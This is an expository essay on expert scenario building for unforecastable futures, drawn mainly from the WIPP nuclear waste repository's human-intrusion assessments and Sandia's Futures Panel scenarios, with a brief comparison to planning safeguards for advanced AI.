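# Expert scenario building for futures that cannot be forecast, from nuclear waste repositories to advanced AI

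## Buried nuclear waste and the problem of future people

Expert scenario building is a method of planning for futures that nobody can forecast. Specialists describe courses of events that might happen, called scenarios, and planners test a design or policy against them. A scenario is useful if it exposes a weakness that the planners can still fix, even if it doesn't predict what will happen. Nuclear waste disposal was one of the harder problems to which the method was applied, because engineers in the United States had to argue that a site would stay safe for 10,000 years. Although geologists can say a good deal about what rock will do over that time, nobody can say much about what people will do above it.

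A repository is a deep underground facility for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. Its operators fill the rooms, seal the shafts and eventually leave, after which the rock has to contain the waste without human maintenance. The United States has one in operation, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico.

### The site and its waste

WIPP lies 26 miles east of Carlsbad. The US Department of Energy runs it and uses it only for waste from the country's defence programmes. The waste is transuranic, meaning it contains man-made elements heavier than uranium, chiefly plutonium. The department's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action to Excavate and Use Additional Disposal Panels* (2026) gives the legal threshold as 100 nanocuries per gram of waste, counting only alpha-emitting transuranic isotopes with half-lives above 20 years (the curie is a unit of radioactivity).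 Most of the waste looks like workshop rubbish, mainly clothing, tools, rags, sludge and soil. Plutonium-239, which dominates the hazard after about 500 years, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. By March 2024 workers had used about 43 per cent of the 175,564 cubic metres that Congress allows, and the department now expects to keep burying waste until about 2083.

The disposal rooms are 655 metres down in bedded salt. The preference for salt dates from 1957, when the National Academy of Sciences told the Atomic Energy Commission, the DOE's predecessor, that salt was the most promising place to look. Rechard (1999) lists the reasons in *Historical Background on Assessing the Performance of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*. Salt beds occur where the earth's crust is stable, and their survival shows that no fresh groundwater has been running through them. Salt is also easy to mine. Most importantly,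 it flows very slowly under the weight of the rock above, closing its own cracks and eventually encasing whatever lies inside it.

The drawback of salt is that it tends to occur together with potash, oil and gas, and people drill for all of these. The problem came to light at Lyons, Kansas, where in 1970 the commission provisionally chose a disused salt mine for its first repository. A year later it learned of many old drill holes very near the site, along with some solution mining, in which operators pump in water to dissolve the salt. State officials already opposed the project, and the commission gave it up in 1972. When the search moved to New Mexico, the planners therefore avoided known reserves and kept a mile away from existing deep wells and five miles from potash mines. These rules dealt with existing holes but not with any that people might drill later.

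### Why the analysis turned on drilling

Calculations suggested that the repository would be very safe if left undisturbed. The National Academies' *Regulatory Compliance and Repository Performance* reviewed them in 1996. In these calculations, brine in contact with the waste would move no more than a few tens of metres in 10,000 years. The estimated peak dose to a person was about a hundred-millionth of a millirem a year, compared with a legal limit of 15 millirem and a natural background of roughly 300. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) cites earlier calculations that found no escape from the undisturbed rooms and shafts for 50,000 years.

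The remaining risk was human intrusion, meaning human activity, such as drilling, that breaches a repository after its closure. A borehole opens a path through the salt to the surface where none existed naturally. In *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates WIPP, describes four ways radioactivity can escape through a borehole. The drill can cut through waste and carry the pieces up, along with material that caves in from the sides of the hole. If pressure in the rooms has risen above 8 megapascals, about 80 times that of the atmosphere, it can force more solid waste up the hole. The same pressure can drive contaminated brine to the surface over hours or days. In the fourth route, brine slowly rises through the borehole into the Culebra, a layer of water-bearing dolomite above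 the salt, and flows sideways to the edge of the site.

WIPP's analysts called a particular combination of such events a "scenario". The scenario that contributed most to the calculated releases through the Culebra requires two boreholes. One passes through the repository into a pocket of pressurised brine beneath it. The brine rises, moves through the waste and leaves by the other borehole.

### The release limits and the exceedance curve

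All this had to satisfy 40 CFR 191, a standard in the Code of Federal Regulations that the EPA first issued in 1985. Its central requirement, the containment rule, limits the total radioactivity that may reach the "accessible environment" (the air, the land surface, open water and any rock outside the controlled area) over the 10,000 years after disposal. Among human intrusions, the rule counts only inadvertent ones, by people who do not know of the waste or its danger.

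A limit on the amount released is unusual, since most countries regulate the dose that a person might receive. The National Academies pointed out that such a limit is practical because nobody has to guess where people will live in the year 9000, what they will eat or which wells they will drink from. But it is somewhat crude, because a curie of plutonium that ends up in brine too salty for cattle to drink counts the same as a curie in a clean aquifer.

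For plutonium the limit is 100 curies for every million curies of transuranic waste in the repository. The committee put WIPP's inventory at closure at around 6 million curies, which gives an allowance of 600 curies, or about 10 kilograms of plutonium-239. Because several elements may escape together, each with its own limit, analysts express the release as a single number:

R = Σ Qᵢ / (f × Lᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the quantity of isotope i that escapes over 10,000 years, Lᵢ is its limit per million curies of waste, and f is the inventory in millions of curies. At R = 1, the release equals the whole allowance. The standard requires that the chance of R exceeding 1 be less than 1 in 10, and that the chance of R exceeding 10 be less than 1 in 1,000. The DOE has to show only a "reasonable expectation" of meeting these requirements, because little can be proved about such a long period.

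Two conditions on probability call for a performance assessment, which estimates how much radioactivity a repository may release over the regulated period, and with what probability. It covers what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what would follow. *Human Intrusion Scenarios for WIPP and YMP* (Stein, 2020) outlines the version that Sandia National Laboratories, the DOE's scientific contractor, ran for WIPP. The analysts first draw 300 sets of plausible values for uncertain quantities at the present site, such as how easily fluid passes through the rock or how much plutonium dissolves in brine. For each set, the computer then generates 10,000 futures, randomly varying when and where people drill, whether a hole strikes pressurised brine, and how the drillers plug it.

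Each batch of 10,000 futures yields an exceedance curve, known formally as a complementary cumulative distribution function. The horizontal axis shows the size of the release, R, and the curve's height at any point is the probability that the total release will be larger than that. The curve never rises from left to right, because exceeding a larger release can't be more likely than exceeding a smaller one. If all 10,000 futures count equally, the curve meets the standard when fewer than 1,000 of them end with R above 1 and fewer than 10 end with R above 10. The analysts average the 300 curves and compare the mean with the two limits.

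One piece of the calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and the National Academies did it. Suppose that people drill N boreholes per square kilometre over the period, each with a cross-section of B square metres. The fraction of the waste that comes up as cuttings is then

F = N × B × 10⁻⁶

The area and height of the rooms cancel out. With 50 boreholes, each 12 inches across, and no drilling in the first century, F is about 3.6 millionths. The permitted fraction is about 100 millionths, so cuttings alone would break the limit only if there were more than 25 times as much drilling.

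That is reassuring about cuttings, but the formula depends on how often people drill and how wide a hole they make, not on the amount of waste, the layout of the rooms or the plutonium content. Those drilling habits will belong to a society that does not exist yet. The committee called any such assessment "inherently arbitrary" and observed that one could devise drilling rates that would make any repository pass or fail. The figure of 50 came from the record of drilling in the region over the previous hundred years, and no measurement at the site can show whether that record has any bearing on the year 7000.

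Analysts often respond to this kind of ignorance by assuming the worst, and the committee thought that WIPP's analysts had gone too far. Their model kept the cracked salt around the rooms permanently open, although salt heals within a few hundred years at most. It also kept every borehole at its full width for 10,000 years. Under those assumptions, almost any two holes could connect through the waste, wherever and whenever people drilled them. This made the estimate pessimistic. It also hid most of the benefit of sealing the repository into separate compartments, because the salt in the model never healed. Such sealing would be cheap and, in the committee's view, highly effective.

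### Judgment, argument and warning

When no experiment can supply a number, someone has to estimate it. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and recording experts' judgments, usually as probabilities. Hora and colleagues defended its use at WIPP by arguing that any complex analysis relies on judgment, at least in the choice of models and data, and that analysts can either collect this judgment openly or leave it where readers will not notice it. This seems right, though an elicited probability is still a guess and can look more certain than the knowledge behind it.

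A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The application the DOE sent to the EPA in October 1996 served as WIPP's safety case. The exceedance curve was its central part, but the EPA also wanted to see the geology, the design, the contents of the drums and the reasons for each modelling choice.

Institutional controls are measures meant to keep people from intruding. Active controls, such as guards and restrictions on land use, need a surviving institution to maintain them. Passive controls are markers and records, which have to work after the institution has gone. In its borehole calculation, the committee assumed that nobody would drill for the first hundred years after closure and that people would drill at the usual rate for the remaining 9,900 years.

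### From the 1985 standard to recertification

The dates matter because the rules changed during the analysis. The early dates come from Rechard, and most of those from 1998 onwards come from EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*.

- 1979: Congress authorised WIPP.
- 1985: The EPA issued 40 CFR 191. A federal appeals court sent the disposal rules back in 1987, but the DOE had agreed with New Mexico to keep working to them, and in 1993 the agency reissued them with the containment limits unchanged.
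- 1990: Sandia began organising a panel of sixteen experts to consider future societies and how they might intrude.
- 1992: Congress made the EPA the regulator of WIPP and required it to review compliance every five years.
- 1996: The EPA issued 40 CFR 194, criteria that settled several assumptions about future drilling by rule.
- 1998: The EPA certified WIPP on 18 May.
- 1999: The first waste went underground on 26 March.
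- 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022: The EPA recertified the site.

Recertification has had to take account of changes at the site. In February 2014 a chemical reaction burst a waste container underground, and the DOE stopped burying waste for nearly three years. It later abandoned part of the contaminated southern end, so the model no longer matched the mine. The calculated releases went up in the next recertification application, partly because of cautious assumptions about the abandoned area, but the EPA found that they were still within the limits. The agency expected another application by 26 November 2026. New Mexico issues a separate permit for the hazardous chemicals in the waste, and on 4 December 2026 the state moved to revoke it in a dispute over drums still stored at Los Alamos, as ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste ...* (2026) reported. The site stays open in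 the meantime.

### The parallel with advanced AI

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that oversee them, face a similar problem. They must decide which safeguards are enough before they know how people will use the systems or how the systems will behave in untested conditions. The possible harm is very large, and there is no record of comparable disasters from which to estimate a frequency, as insurers do for house fires. Much also depends on the choices of developers under commercial pressure, officials, ordinary users, and the few people who want to cause damage. WIPP's planners had to find a way to describe possible futures, decide which to take seriously, and show others their reasoning, and planners for AI need one too.

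The two problems also differ greatly. A repository has to last for 10,000 years, while a plan for AI may be out of date within months. AI developers can watch what happens and correct their assumptions, but nobody can do this for the year 9000. AI developers also face adversaries who study their defences to find a way round them, whereas the driller in WIPP's calculations does not know that the waste is there.

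## Whether the behaviour of future societies can be given a probability

WIPP's assessment took its drilling rate from about a century of local records and applied it to the next 10,000 years. People who worked on American repositories disagreed about whether a number obtained this way, or any other way, could count as a probability. In 1991 researchers working for Sandia collected probabilities for the behaviour of future societies from experts. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, through which the US National Academy of Sciences advises the government, concluded that science could not provide such probabilities.

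### Forecasts, scenarios and assumptions

Predictions, probabilistic forecasts and projections are different kinds of statement about the future. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, for example that half of WIPP's plutonium-239 will have decayed in about 24,000 years. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. One team of Sandia's experts put the chance that resource prices would more than double in the two centuries after closure at 70 per cent. A projection is a claim about what would happen if a present rate or trend continued. The National Academies' figure of 50 boreholes per square kilometre is a projection because it assumes that people will go on drilling as they did in the twentieth century.

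A scenario describes a course of events and need not have a probability. In one that the experts wrote for WIPP, northern Mexico and the south-western United States form a new country, and in the upheaval people forget about the site, except perhaps for folklore about buried treasure. A stipulated assumption is a value that somebody fixes so that the calculation can go ahead. Hora and colleagues quote one from the guidance to the 1985 standard, which says that near sedimentary rock, analysts need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. This limit applies however many boreholes people eventually drill.

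A number that starts as a projection can end up looking like a forecast without anyone remarking on the change. For example, analysts may project a drilling rate from old records and enter it into a computer model as an average, where it then helps determine the height of an exceedance curve.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can work out the odds or estimate them from a record, as with dice or fire insurance. He called the other cases "uncertainty", which later writers call Knightian uncertainty. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes. Volcanic eruptions are fairly close to risk in Knight's sense, since geologists can estimate their frequency from the dates of past ones. What people will want to mine in the year 7000 is an example of Knightian uncertainty.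 Future society as a whole is deeply uncertain, and Sandia's four teams did not even divide it up in the same way. One team sorted futures by technology and political control, and another sorted them by how fast the world uses up its resources.

### The case against a probability

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in Nevada. In 1987 Congress told the DOE to concentrate on it as the possible burial place for spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. Five years later Congress put two questions to the National Academy of Sciences. Could guards and other active controls keep the risk of intrusion acceptable? And could anyone make "scientifically supportable predictions" of the probability that people would breach the repository within 10,000 years? The committee's answer to both, in the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), was no. The National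 Academy of Sciences' *Executive Summary* gives the argument in brief and a later chapter gives it in full. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The risk from intrusion is the frequency of intrusion multiplied by the harm that each one does.
2. The frequency depends on what people will want from the ground, how they will look for it, and whether they will know about the waste.
3. All of these can change within decades or centuries, and there is no scientific method for projecting them over thousands of years.
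4. The frequency is therefore unknowable, and so is any total risk that includes it.
5. Engineers can, however, calculate the harm from an intrusion once somebody has specified it.

Most of the evidence concerns the third step. A hundred years before the committee wrote, nobody had the equipment to pump water from as deep as it lies under Yucca Mountain, and most Americans farmed and grew their own food. Future prospectors may survey the rock remotely and hardly drill at all. We can learn little from old monuments about how long a warning will last, because we see the ones that survived and cannot count the rest. The committee thought the drilling records were good but doubted their relevance to the far future.

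The committee objected only to forecasting human behaviour. It believed that scientists could assess the rock, groundwater, earthquakes and volcanoes at Yucca Mountain over about a million years.

The committee therefore proposed a test that assumes drilling occurs instead of assigning it a probability. In the test, someone using present-day equipment drills a single hole through a waste canister to the aquifer below and seals it carelessly. The resulting risk to the people most exposed should be no greater than the limit for an undisturbed repository. This excludes the risk to the drillers and the risk from material they bring up. When EPA (2001) issued its rule for the site, it noted that Congress had required the rule to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings.

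The committee's argument is strong on frequencies, but it concludes rather quickly that a probability with no scientific basis has no use. Its members made judgements about likelihood themselves. They wrote that some type of intrusion "might be likely at some time in the future", and they expected guards and records to reduce the risk for a while. They also chose a badly sealed borehole as a reasonable test, rather than a tunnel or a bomb. It is hard to see how they could have made that choice without some idea of what people are likely to do.

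### The case for asking anyway

Hora and colleagues had already argued that judgment enters any such analysis, openly or not. For example, the 1985 standard's guidance let analysts leave out any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. An analyst who leaves a transport tunnel out of the model on those grounds has made a probability judgment about future engineers, even if the report never mentions tunnels. If the experts had not been asked, whoever built the model would have made that judgment instead.

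They called predicting the future "folly", and suggested that the experts' descriptions of possible societies might be worth more than their probabilities. The probabilities were meant to express what the experts believed, including how unsure they were. Someone can hold such a belief without a record of past frequencies, and others can dispute it.

But an explicit belief can still be based on very little knowledge. One of the three authors, von Winterfeldt, later stressed this himself in *Preventing Human Intrusion into a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (1994), a literature review for the 1995 committee. He wrote that a full probabilistic treatment would need, to begin with, complete lists of future societies and of the ways each might break in. The only complete lists he could think of were trivial, such as "more advanced than us" and "less advanced than us". Probabilities seemed meaningful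 to him only in fairly simple cases, such as extending existing patterns of drilling. He asked whether any expert knows more than anyone else about how advanced society will be in 1,000 years, and his own unease with the question suggested to him that there was little to know.

### Two questions, near and far

How much it matters that a probability is poorly supported depends on the question. One of Sandia's teams put the chance that the United States will still control the WIPP site in 10,000 years at 0.001. The history of states gives no reason to prefer that figure to one a thousand times smaller. If the chance of losing control were the same every year, 0.001 would imply that control lasts about 1,450 years on average. An average of 500 years would lower the chance to about two in a billion. A sensible planner would act the same way on either figure, because both are too low to justify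 relying on American guards that far ahead. The 1995 committee reached the same practical conclusion without a number, because experience of institutions supports assumptions about them for a few centuries at most.

Another team had more trouble with a shorter period when it considered how long active controls would last if present trends continued. Three of its members thought the chance of the controls surviving would halve every 25 years, leaving 0.4 per cent after 200 years. The fourth put it at 90 per cent after 200 years, falling to zero after 2,000. This disagreement does affect the plan, since someone has to decide whether long-term guarding is worth paying for.

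The second question is whether people will drill at the site in the next century. For more than half of that time the DOE expects to be still burying waste there, with staff on the spot. The more interesting period begins at closure, and a third team estimated the chance of drilling in the 200 years that follow. It thought natural gas the most likely target. If effective government control had lapsed, it put the chance of drilling at 0.4 with rising resource prices and 0.2 without. With a 0.7 chance of rising prices, this gives

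0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.34

The team also gave a 0.2 chance that effective control would lapse, so the chance of drilling at the site is 0.34 × 0.2, or about 7 per cent. This forecast is based on known gas, a market and local drilling records. A critic can also change one part and recalculate. If the chance of a lapse is 0.5, for instance, the chance of drilling rises to 17 per cent.

The published calculation reaches 0.068 but then mistakenly uses 0.272, which is 0.34 multiplied by 0.8, the chance that control holds. It therefore gives an expected 0.544 boreholes per square mile, when the team's own answers imply 0.136. Readers can find the mistake because Hora and colleagues printed every step, which is a good argument for making judgments explicit.

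### How well experts forecast over decades

Nobody can check a forecast for the year 9000, but there is some evidence on how accurate shorter-term forecasts are. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Typically they had to say how likely something was to increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average they did little better than a person who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

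*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023) tested longer-range forecasts on two subjects where change is slow and rare, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chance of change within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the researchers scored these estimates against events. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. To see how much the results depended on luck, the researchers rescored the forecasts against histories that might have happened. The specialists' advantage grew in a history where Iran acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared in one where there was a nuclear war.

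These results do not show that long-range forecasting is hopeless. They suggest that skill depends on the subject, and that it can last for decades on some of them. For WIPP the result on borders is the discouraging one, because the question of who will govern New Mexico is largely a question about borders. Specialist knowledge did not help with those even over 25 years, and the repository has to last 400 times as long. (Forecasts about AI mostly cover years or decades, so someone will at least be able to score them.)

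### Why a detailed story seems likely

Scenarios have a further difficulty, which comes from their detail. Suppose that a story about intrusion has five steps: the government falls, the records disappear, the markers erode, gas prices rise, and a company drills. Suppose also that each step has a 0.8 chance of happening, given the ones before it. Every step is then likely, but the probability of the whole story is

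0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Adding a detail to a scenario usually makes it less probable and can never make it more so. Von Winterfeldt pointed out that a scenario detailed enough to feel real has a probability close to zero, though it can still help in working out consequences.

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), described a test on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate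 was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge likelihood partly by how well a story matches their idea of how things happen. The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which seems unexplained without it.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because every particular story about it is improbable. If there are twenty mutually exclusive ways to breach a repository, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of a breach is 40 per cent.

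### Planning without weights

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, proposed a different use for scenarios in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Lempert and others developed it into a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and a standard of success, then run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the uncertain assumptions without saying how likely any combination is. Then they look for what the failures have in common. If a water company's plan fails mainly when rainfall drops and imported supplies shrink at the same time, the company can watch for those conditions, strengthen the plan against them and run the test again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the future someone thinks most likely.

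In the National Academies' borehole calculation for WIPP, cuttings alone would exceed the limit only if there were more than 1,250 boreholes per square kilometre. People can discuss whether drilling on that scale is plausible enough to worry about more easily than they can estimate the drilling rate in the year 7000, which they don't need to know to use the result.

The 1995 committee's single borehole is also a stress test without a probability, but the committee advised against using many scenarios to judge compliance. It feared that the regulator and the developer would end up claiming to have covered every reasonable future, a claim nobody could defend. It conceded that many scenarios might help engineers find a better design. On this view the two approaches are reasonably compatible, because designers can use varied scenarios to look for weak points and licence applicants can still know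 in advance what the test is.

Planners have limited money and can't prepare for everything, so they have to give some futures more weight than others, even if they don't assign probabilities. One of Sandia's teams listed an extraterrestrial attack among the catastrophes that might make people forget the site, then set it aside as too unlikely to matter. That was reasonable, but it was already a weighting. Choosing a range for each assumption is also a weighting, because a future outside the range gets no weight.

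Lempert and others can accept much of this and reply that the weights should come at the end, when the analysts know which ones affect the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a certain kind of failure occurred. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying if the probability of that failure is greater than C / L. For a safeguard costing 1 million dollars against a loss of 50 million, the threshold is 2 per cent. Two experts who put the probability at 5 and 40 per cent should therefore both buy it, despite their wide disagreement. Sealing WIPP into separate compartments was a decision of this kind.

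Von Winterfeldt himself recommended shortening the period anyone has to think about. Every ten years, one panel would try to imagine how people might break into the repository over the next century or so, and a second would look for ways to stop them. This would bring the forecasts closer to the range in which experts have shown some skill, but only as long as an institution exists to convene the panels.

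The reply works less well when a measure could do harm as well as good. Two of Sandia's four teams wanted planners to consider leaving WIPP unmarked, in case markers drew people to it. The 1995 committee thought markers could also draw people to Yucca Mountain once other knowledge of the site had been lost, but judged that their benefits outweighed the disadvantages, at least in the near term. More scenarios would include both people who dig out of curiosity and people who heed the warning, and planners would still have to decide which were more likely.

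## How sixteen experts built pictures of the next 10,000 years

Sandia's Futures Panel, a group of experts on future societies, had to estimate probabilities of intrusion for WIPP's performance assessment and describe future people to a second panel, which would design markers to warn them off. Sandia adapted the panel's procedure from NUREG-1150, a government study of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. The experts in that study estimated quantities that engineers had already defined fairly well, whereas the Futures Panel had to work out what was worth estimating.

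### Choosing and briefing the panel

Hora and colleagues describe the selection in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Sandia's staff first listed the disciplines they wanted, including law, physics, agriculture, climatology and futures research (the study of possible long-term changes in society). They then used professional societies, government agencies, public-interest groups and journals to find people who could suggest candidates. In late May 1990 they sent 71 letters asking for nominations, and recipients could nominate themselves. They received 126 nominations. Sandia wrote to the nominees on 6 June, and by noon on 25 June it had 70 letters of interest.

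A committee of three university professors from outside Sandia chose sixteen of the seventy. Their criteria included evidence of expertise, professional reputation, impartiality and having no financial or personal stake in the result. They also had to balance the disciplines within each team of four and the outside interests across the whole panel, and to group experts who were near one another so that the teams could meet. The committee was not independent of the study, because one of its members, Hora, later questioned the experts and co-wrote the report.

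The balance was also imperfect because no women accepted Sandia's invitations, according to *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Benford, 2000), a memoir of the work by a physicist and science-fiction writer on the panel. Two teams seem to have thought the range of people was too narrow. The Boston team wanted the marker designers to consult women, local residents and minority groups, and the Southwest team wanted Hispanic members on the marker panel.

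The experts first met in Albuquerque in August 1990. They toured WIPP, heard talks on the site, the regulations and the region's culture, and practised expressing their judgments as probabilities. Sandia then gave them two months and asked each for about two weeks' work. They could consider any kind of accidental intrusion, although the 1985 standard did not require them to consider anything worse than drilling. At a second meeting, the teams presented and discussed their futures. Hora and von Winterfeldt then questioned each team in tape-recorded sessions. Sandia sent its write-up to the experts for correction and printed the teams' own reports as submitted.

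This is a good procedure to copy, except that the teams did not work fully independently. The four teams were supposed to reach their answers separately, but Benford later learned that his team had finished first and that the others had known its result before they finished. Agreement among the teams is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A later organiser could avoid the problem by holding back every report until the last one arrives.

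### Working back from the damage

The Boston team started with the ways people could physically damage the repository and worked back to the kinds of society that might do it. It called the results generic futures, broad scenarios that each represent many possible histories. WIPP will be vulnerable to boring, excavation, explosions and seeping water whatever happens to society, so the team could list these events without predicting anything. It then listed seven types of activity that might cause them, such as mining, dam building and waste disposal, and five features of society that might encourage those activities, such as a dense population or advanced technology. The team paired events with activities on one grid and activities with social features on another, and marked each pairing as likely, possible or unlikely. Joining the likely pairings gave 21 cases, and the team worked out four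 of them in detail.

One of the four involves a dam. A drought, or new industry in south-eastern New Mexico, creates a need for stored water. A developer builds a reservoir near WIPP, either without knowing about the waste or without being able to judge the risk. Water then seeps down through fractures and old boreholes and begins to erode the salt. The team rated the chance of a nearby reservoir damaging the site as medium to high, but Sandia considered dams unsuitable for the performance assessment because it did not expect them to cause a release within 10,000 years. Working backwards depends on a sound list of vulnerabilities, and the team judging this groundwater question consisted of a lawyer, a sociologist, a physicist and a futures researcher.

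The grids also covered only high levels of each social feature. The team admitted that low levels needed the same treatment but did not provide it. For instance, none of the 21 cases is devoted to a poor, thinly populated society with simple tools.

The team also wrote ten point futures, each a highly detailed imagined history, to go beyond what such a grid could produce. In one, a religious cult drills for scrolls that contain the meaning of life. In another, thieves have carried off the surface markers as ornaments, and engineers dig a high-speed tunnel from Houston to Los Angeles within a few hundred feet of the waste. Only one of the ten ends without an intrusion. In it, a museum, a theme park and a cartoon character called Nickey Nuke keep the memory of WIPP alive for 10,000 years.

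In "Buried Treasure, 2091," for example, New Mexico secedes from a declining United States in 2048 and joins Mexico in 2071. Officials lose some of the American records and can't easily get at the rest, which are in Washington. A partly true legend survives that the Americans once poured a fortune into a hole near Carlsbad. Treasure hunters funded by speculators in Minsk find the site and take the warnings for a trick to frighten off thieves. Each marker they uncover makes them more certain, and they dig until they break into a storage room.

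The team put the chance of New Mexico seceding and joining Mexico at "very low to nil", but it called the chance of losing institutional memory by some route "middling". It explained that its probabilities referred to the social setting and the motive, and that the names and dates were there to make the setting believable. This is a sensible way round the problem that every added detail makes a story less likely, but it only works if readers ignore the details when they judge the odds.

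A point future can also lead to practical suggestions. In one, a mining company run by feminists ignores the markers after discovering that 97 per cent of WIPP's planners were middle-aged or older white men. The story is rather a caricature, but it led the team to suggest an easy precaution, asking women and minorities about the plans and keeping a record of having done so. After considering the tunnel, the team suggested that markers should also guard against people who approach from the side.

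This method tends to miss whatever the experts take for granted. In one long point future about solar-powered industry in the desert, the Soviet Union is competing with the United States in 2100. Sandia published it in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Working forward from the present

The Southwest team took the opposite direction. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, describes their six steps. They fixed their assumptions, listed environmental changes that could make intrusion more likely, and then listed social and economic factors that could do the same. They rated each factor low, medium or high for three periods after guarding ends: the first century, the rest of the first thousand years, and the remaining nine thousand. For example, they rated a change of political control medium for the first century and high after that. They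 used the ratings to choose a set of scenarios, which they then wrote.

Most of the scenarios follow patterns of technological change. If technology advances, robotic "mole miners" might tunnel sideways into the waste, where no surface marker could stop them. If it collapses and recovers, oil prospectors in the year 5623 might have the drills to reach the waste but not the knowledge to recognise it. The team called this pattern the "seesaw" and found it the most dangerous, because a society much more advanced than ours could probably deal with the radioactivity, and a much simpler one could not reach the waste.

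"The Free State of Chihuahua", by the social scientist Harry Otway, concerns political control instead. By 2583 both the United States and Mexico have broken up, and New Mexico, Arizona and parts of Texas and Colorado have joined a new country based in northern Mexico. People who left the former American territory wrecked most of its industry as they went. The Free State has little oil and poor credit, so it survives by salvaging old machinery. Its "resource archaeologists" dig up the ruins of Sandia's laboratories and find maps of WIPP and photographs of barrels full of tools, cables and clothing, but nothing about radiation. At the site, some argue that such elaborate markers must mean danger. Others reply that no danger could last 500 years, and that the place was probably a shrine where people left objects for later generations to find. The second group wins, and the diggers break open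 the containers.

Otway added a happier version in which the Free State grows rich, pays for archaeology out of pride in its history, and still excavates WIPP. Changing a scenario in this way is a useful test because it shows which parts matter. The intrusion requires a society that has lost the warning but still knows the location and has a reason to dig, whether or not that society is poor.

Working forward also misses some possibilities, because analysts tend to follow trends they can already see and need rules to limit how many possibilities they consider. Benford and colleagues ruled out collisions with objects from space in their first step, yet a later scenario includes asteroid impacts among the causes of civilisation's collapse. They were more careful about biology, where they imagined engineered microbes that prospect for minerals inside rock. They used these microbes as an example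 of what any probability assessment has to leave out, because nobody can say what such a technology would do or how to warn its users.

The team's last scenario, "Stasis", describes what would have to happen for the site to stay undisturbed. Suppose that it stays intact only if a series of independent events all go right, and that each has a 99.9 per cent chance. With 100 such events, the chance that all go right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. With 1,000, it is about 37 per cent. In the story, Congress has to pay for closing the site and then for the markers, and after that nearly all of the 10,000 years still remain. The scenario is a fair warning against assuming that the site will stay undisturbed by default. But the number of events depends on how finely one divides up history, and real events are rarely independent, so the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely intrusion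 is.

### Attitudes to resources, and combinations of factors

Washington A, the first of two teams from the Washington area, thought the main question was how much people would want to extract from the ground. It described four broad futures. In "Continuity", population and consumption keep growing much as they do now. In "Radical Increase", both demand and the technology for meeting it grow enormously. "Radical Discontinuity" covers wars and political collapse. In "Steady-State Resources", population is stable or falling, and people recycle nearly everything and rely on renewable energy. The team expected history to move between these futures, perhaps several times.

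The team worked out one example from "Continuity", a search for natural gas. Drillers had sunk 1,029 wells in the region in the 69 years from 1919. The team divided the world's possible remaining gas by annual consumption, which gives 140 years, and rounded this up to 200. In the example, demand and prices rise, and drilling around WIPP climbs to twice its historical rate, then falls to nothing as the gas runs out. Security at the site slowly becomes less reliable. If it fails, there is an even chance that knowledge of the hazard has gone too, and a gas company then drills into the waste. The team put the chance of this at 3.5 per cent over the 200 years, but at 71 per cent if security collapsed immediately. It concluded that guards should stay as long as gas is worth extracting.

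That advice seems sound, but one assumption behind the figures does not. As with Boston's dam, careful social reasoning was combined with a mistake about the rock. The team assumed that the contaminated area would spread two metres a year in each horizontal direction, which would more than double its size in 200 years. In the calculations that the National Academies later reviewed, the brine hardly moved.

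Starting from attitudes to resources also makes other motives look minor. The team thought a steady-state society would be safer almost by definition, because it would have little reason to drill. But the Free State's scavengers dig up WIPP because they reuse everything they can find, and a society that recycles keenly might likewise want the several hundred thousand steel drums buried there.

The second team, Washington B, built its futures by combining a few factors, including resource prices, the ability to change the weather or import water, and the strength of government control. It gave each factor a few possible levels and formed every combination. Three factors with two levels each, for example, give eight futures. For each combination, the team asked whether people would know about nuclear waste, what they would be doing near the site, and how that might disturb it. When prices are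 high, a company has a reason to drill for gas, and nobody stops it unless the government is strong enough to deny it access. Comparing the futures with weak and strong government shows the effect of government control, which is hard to see in a single story.

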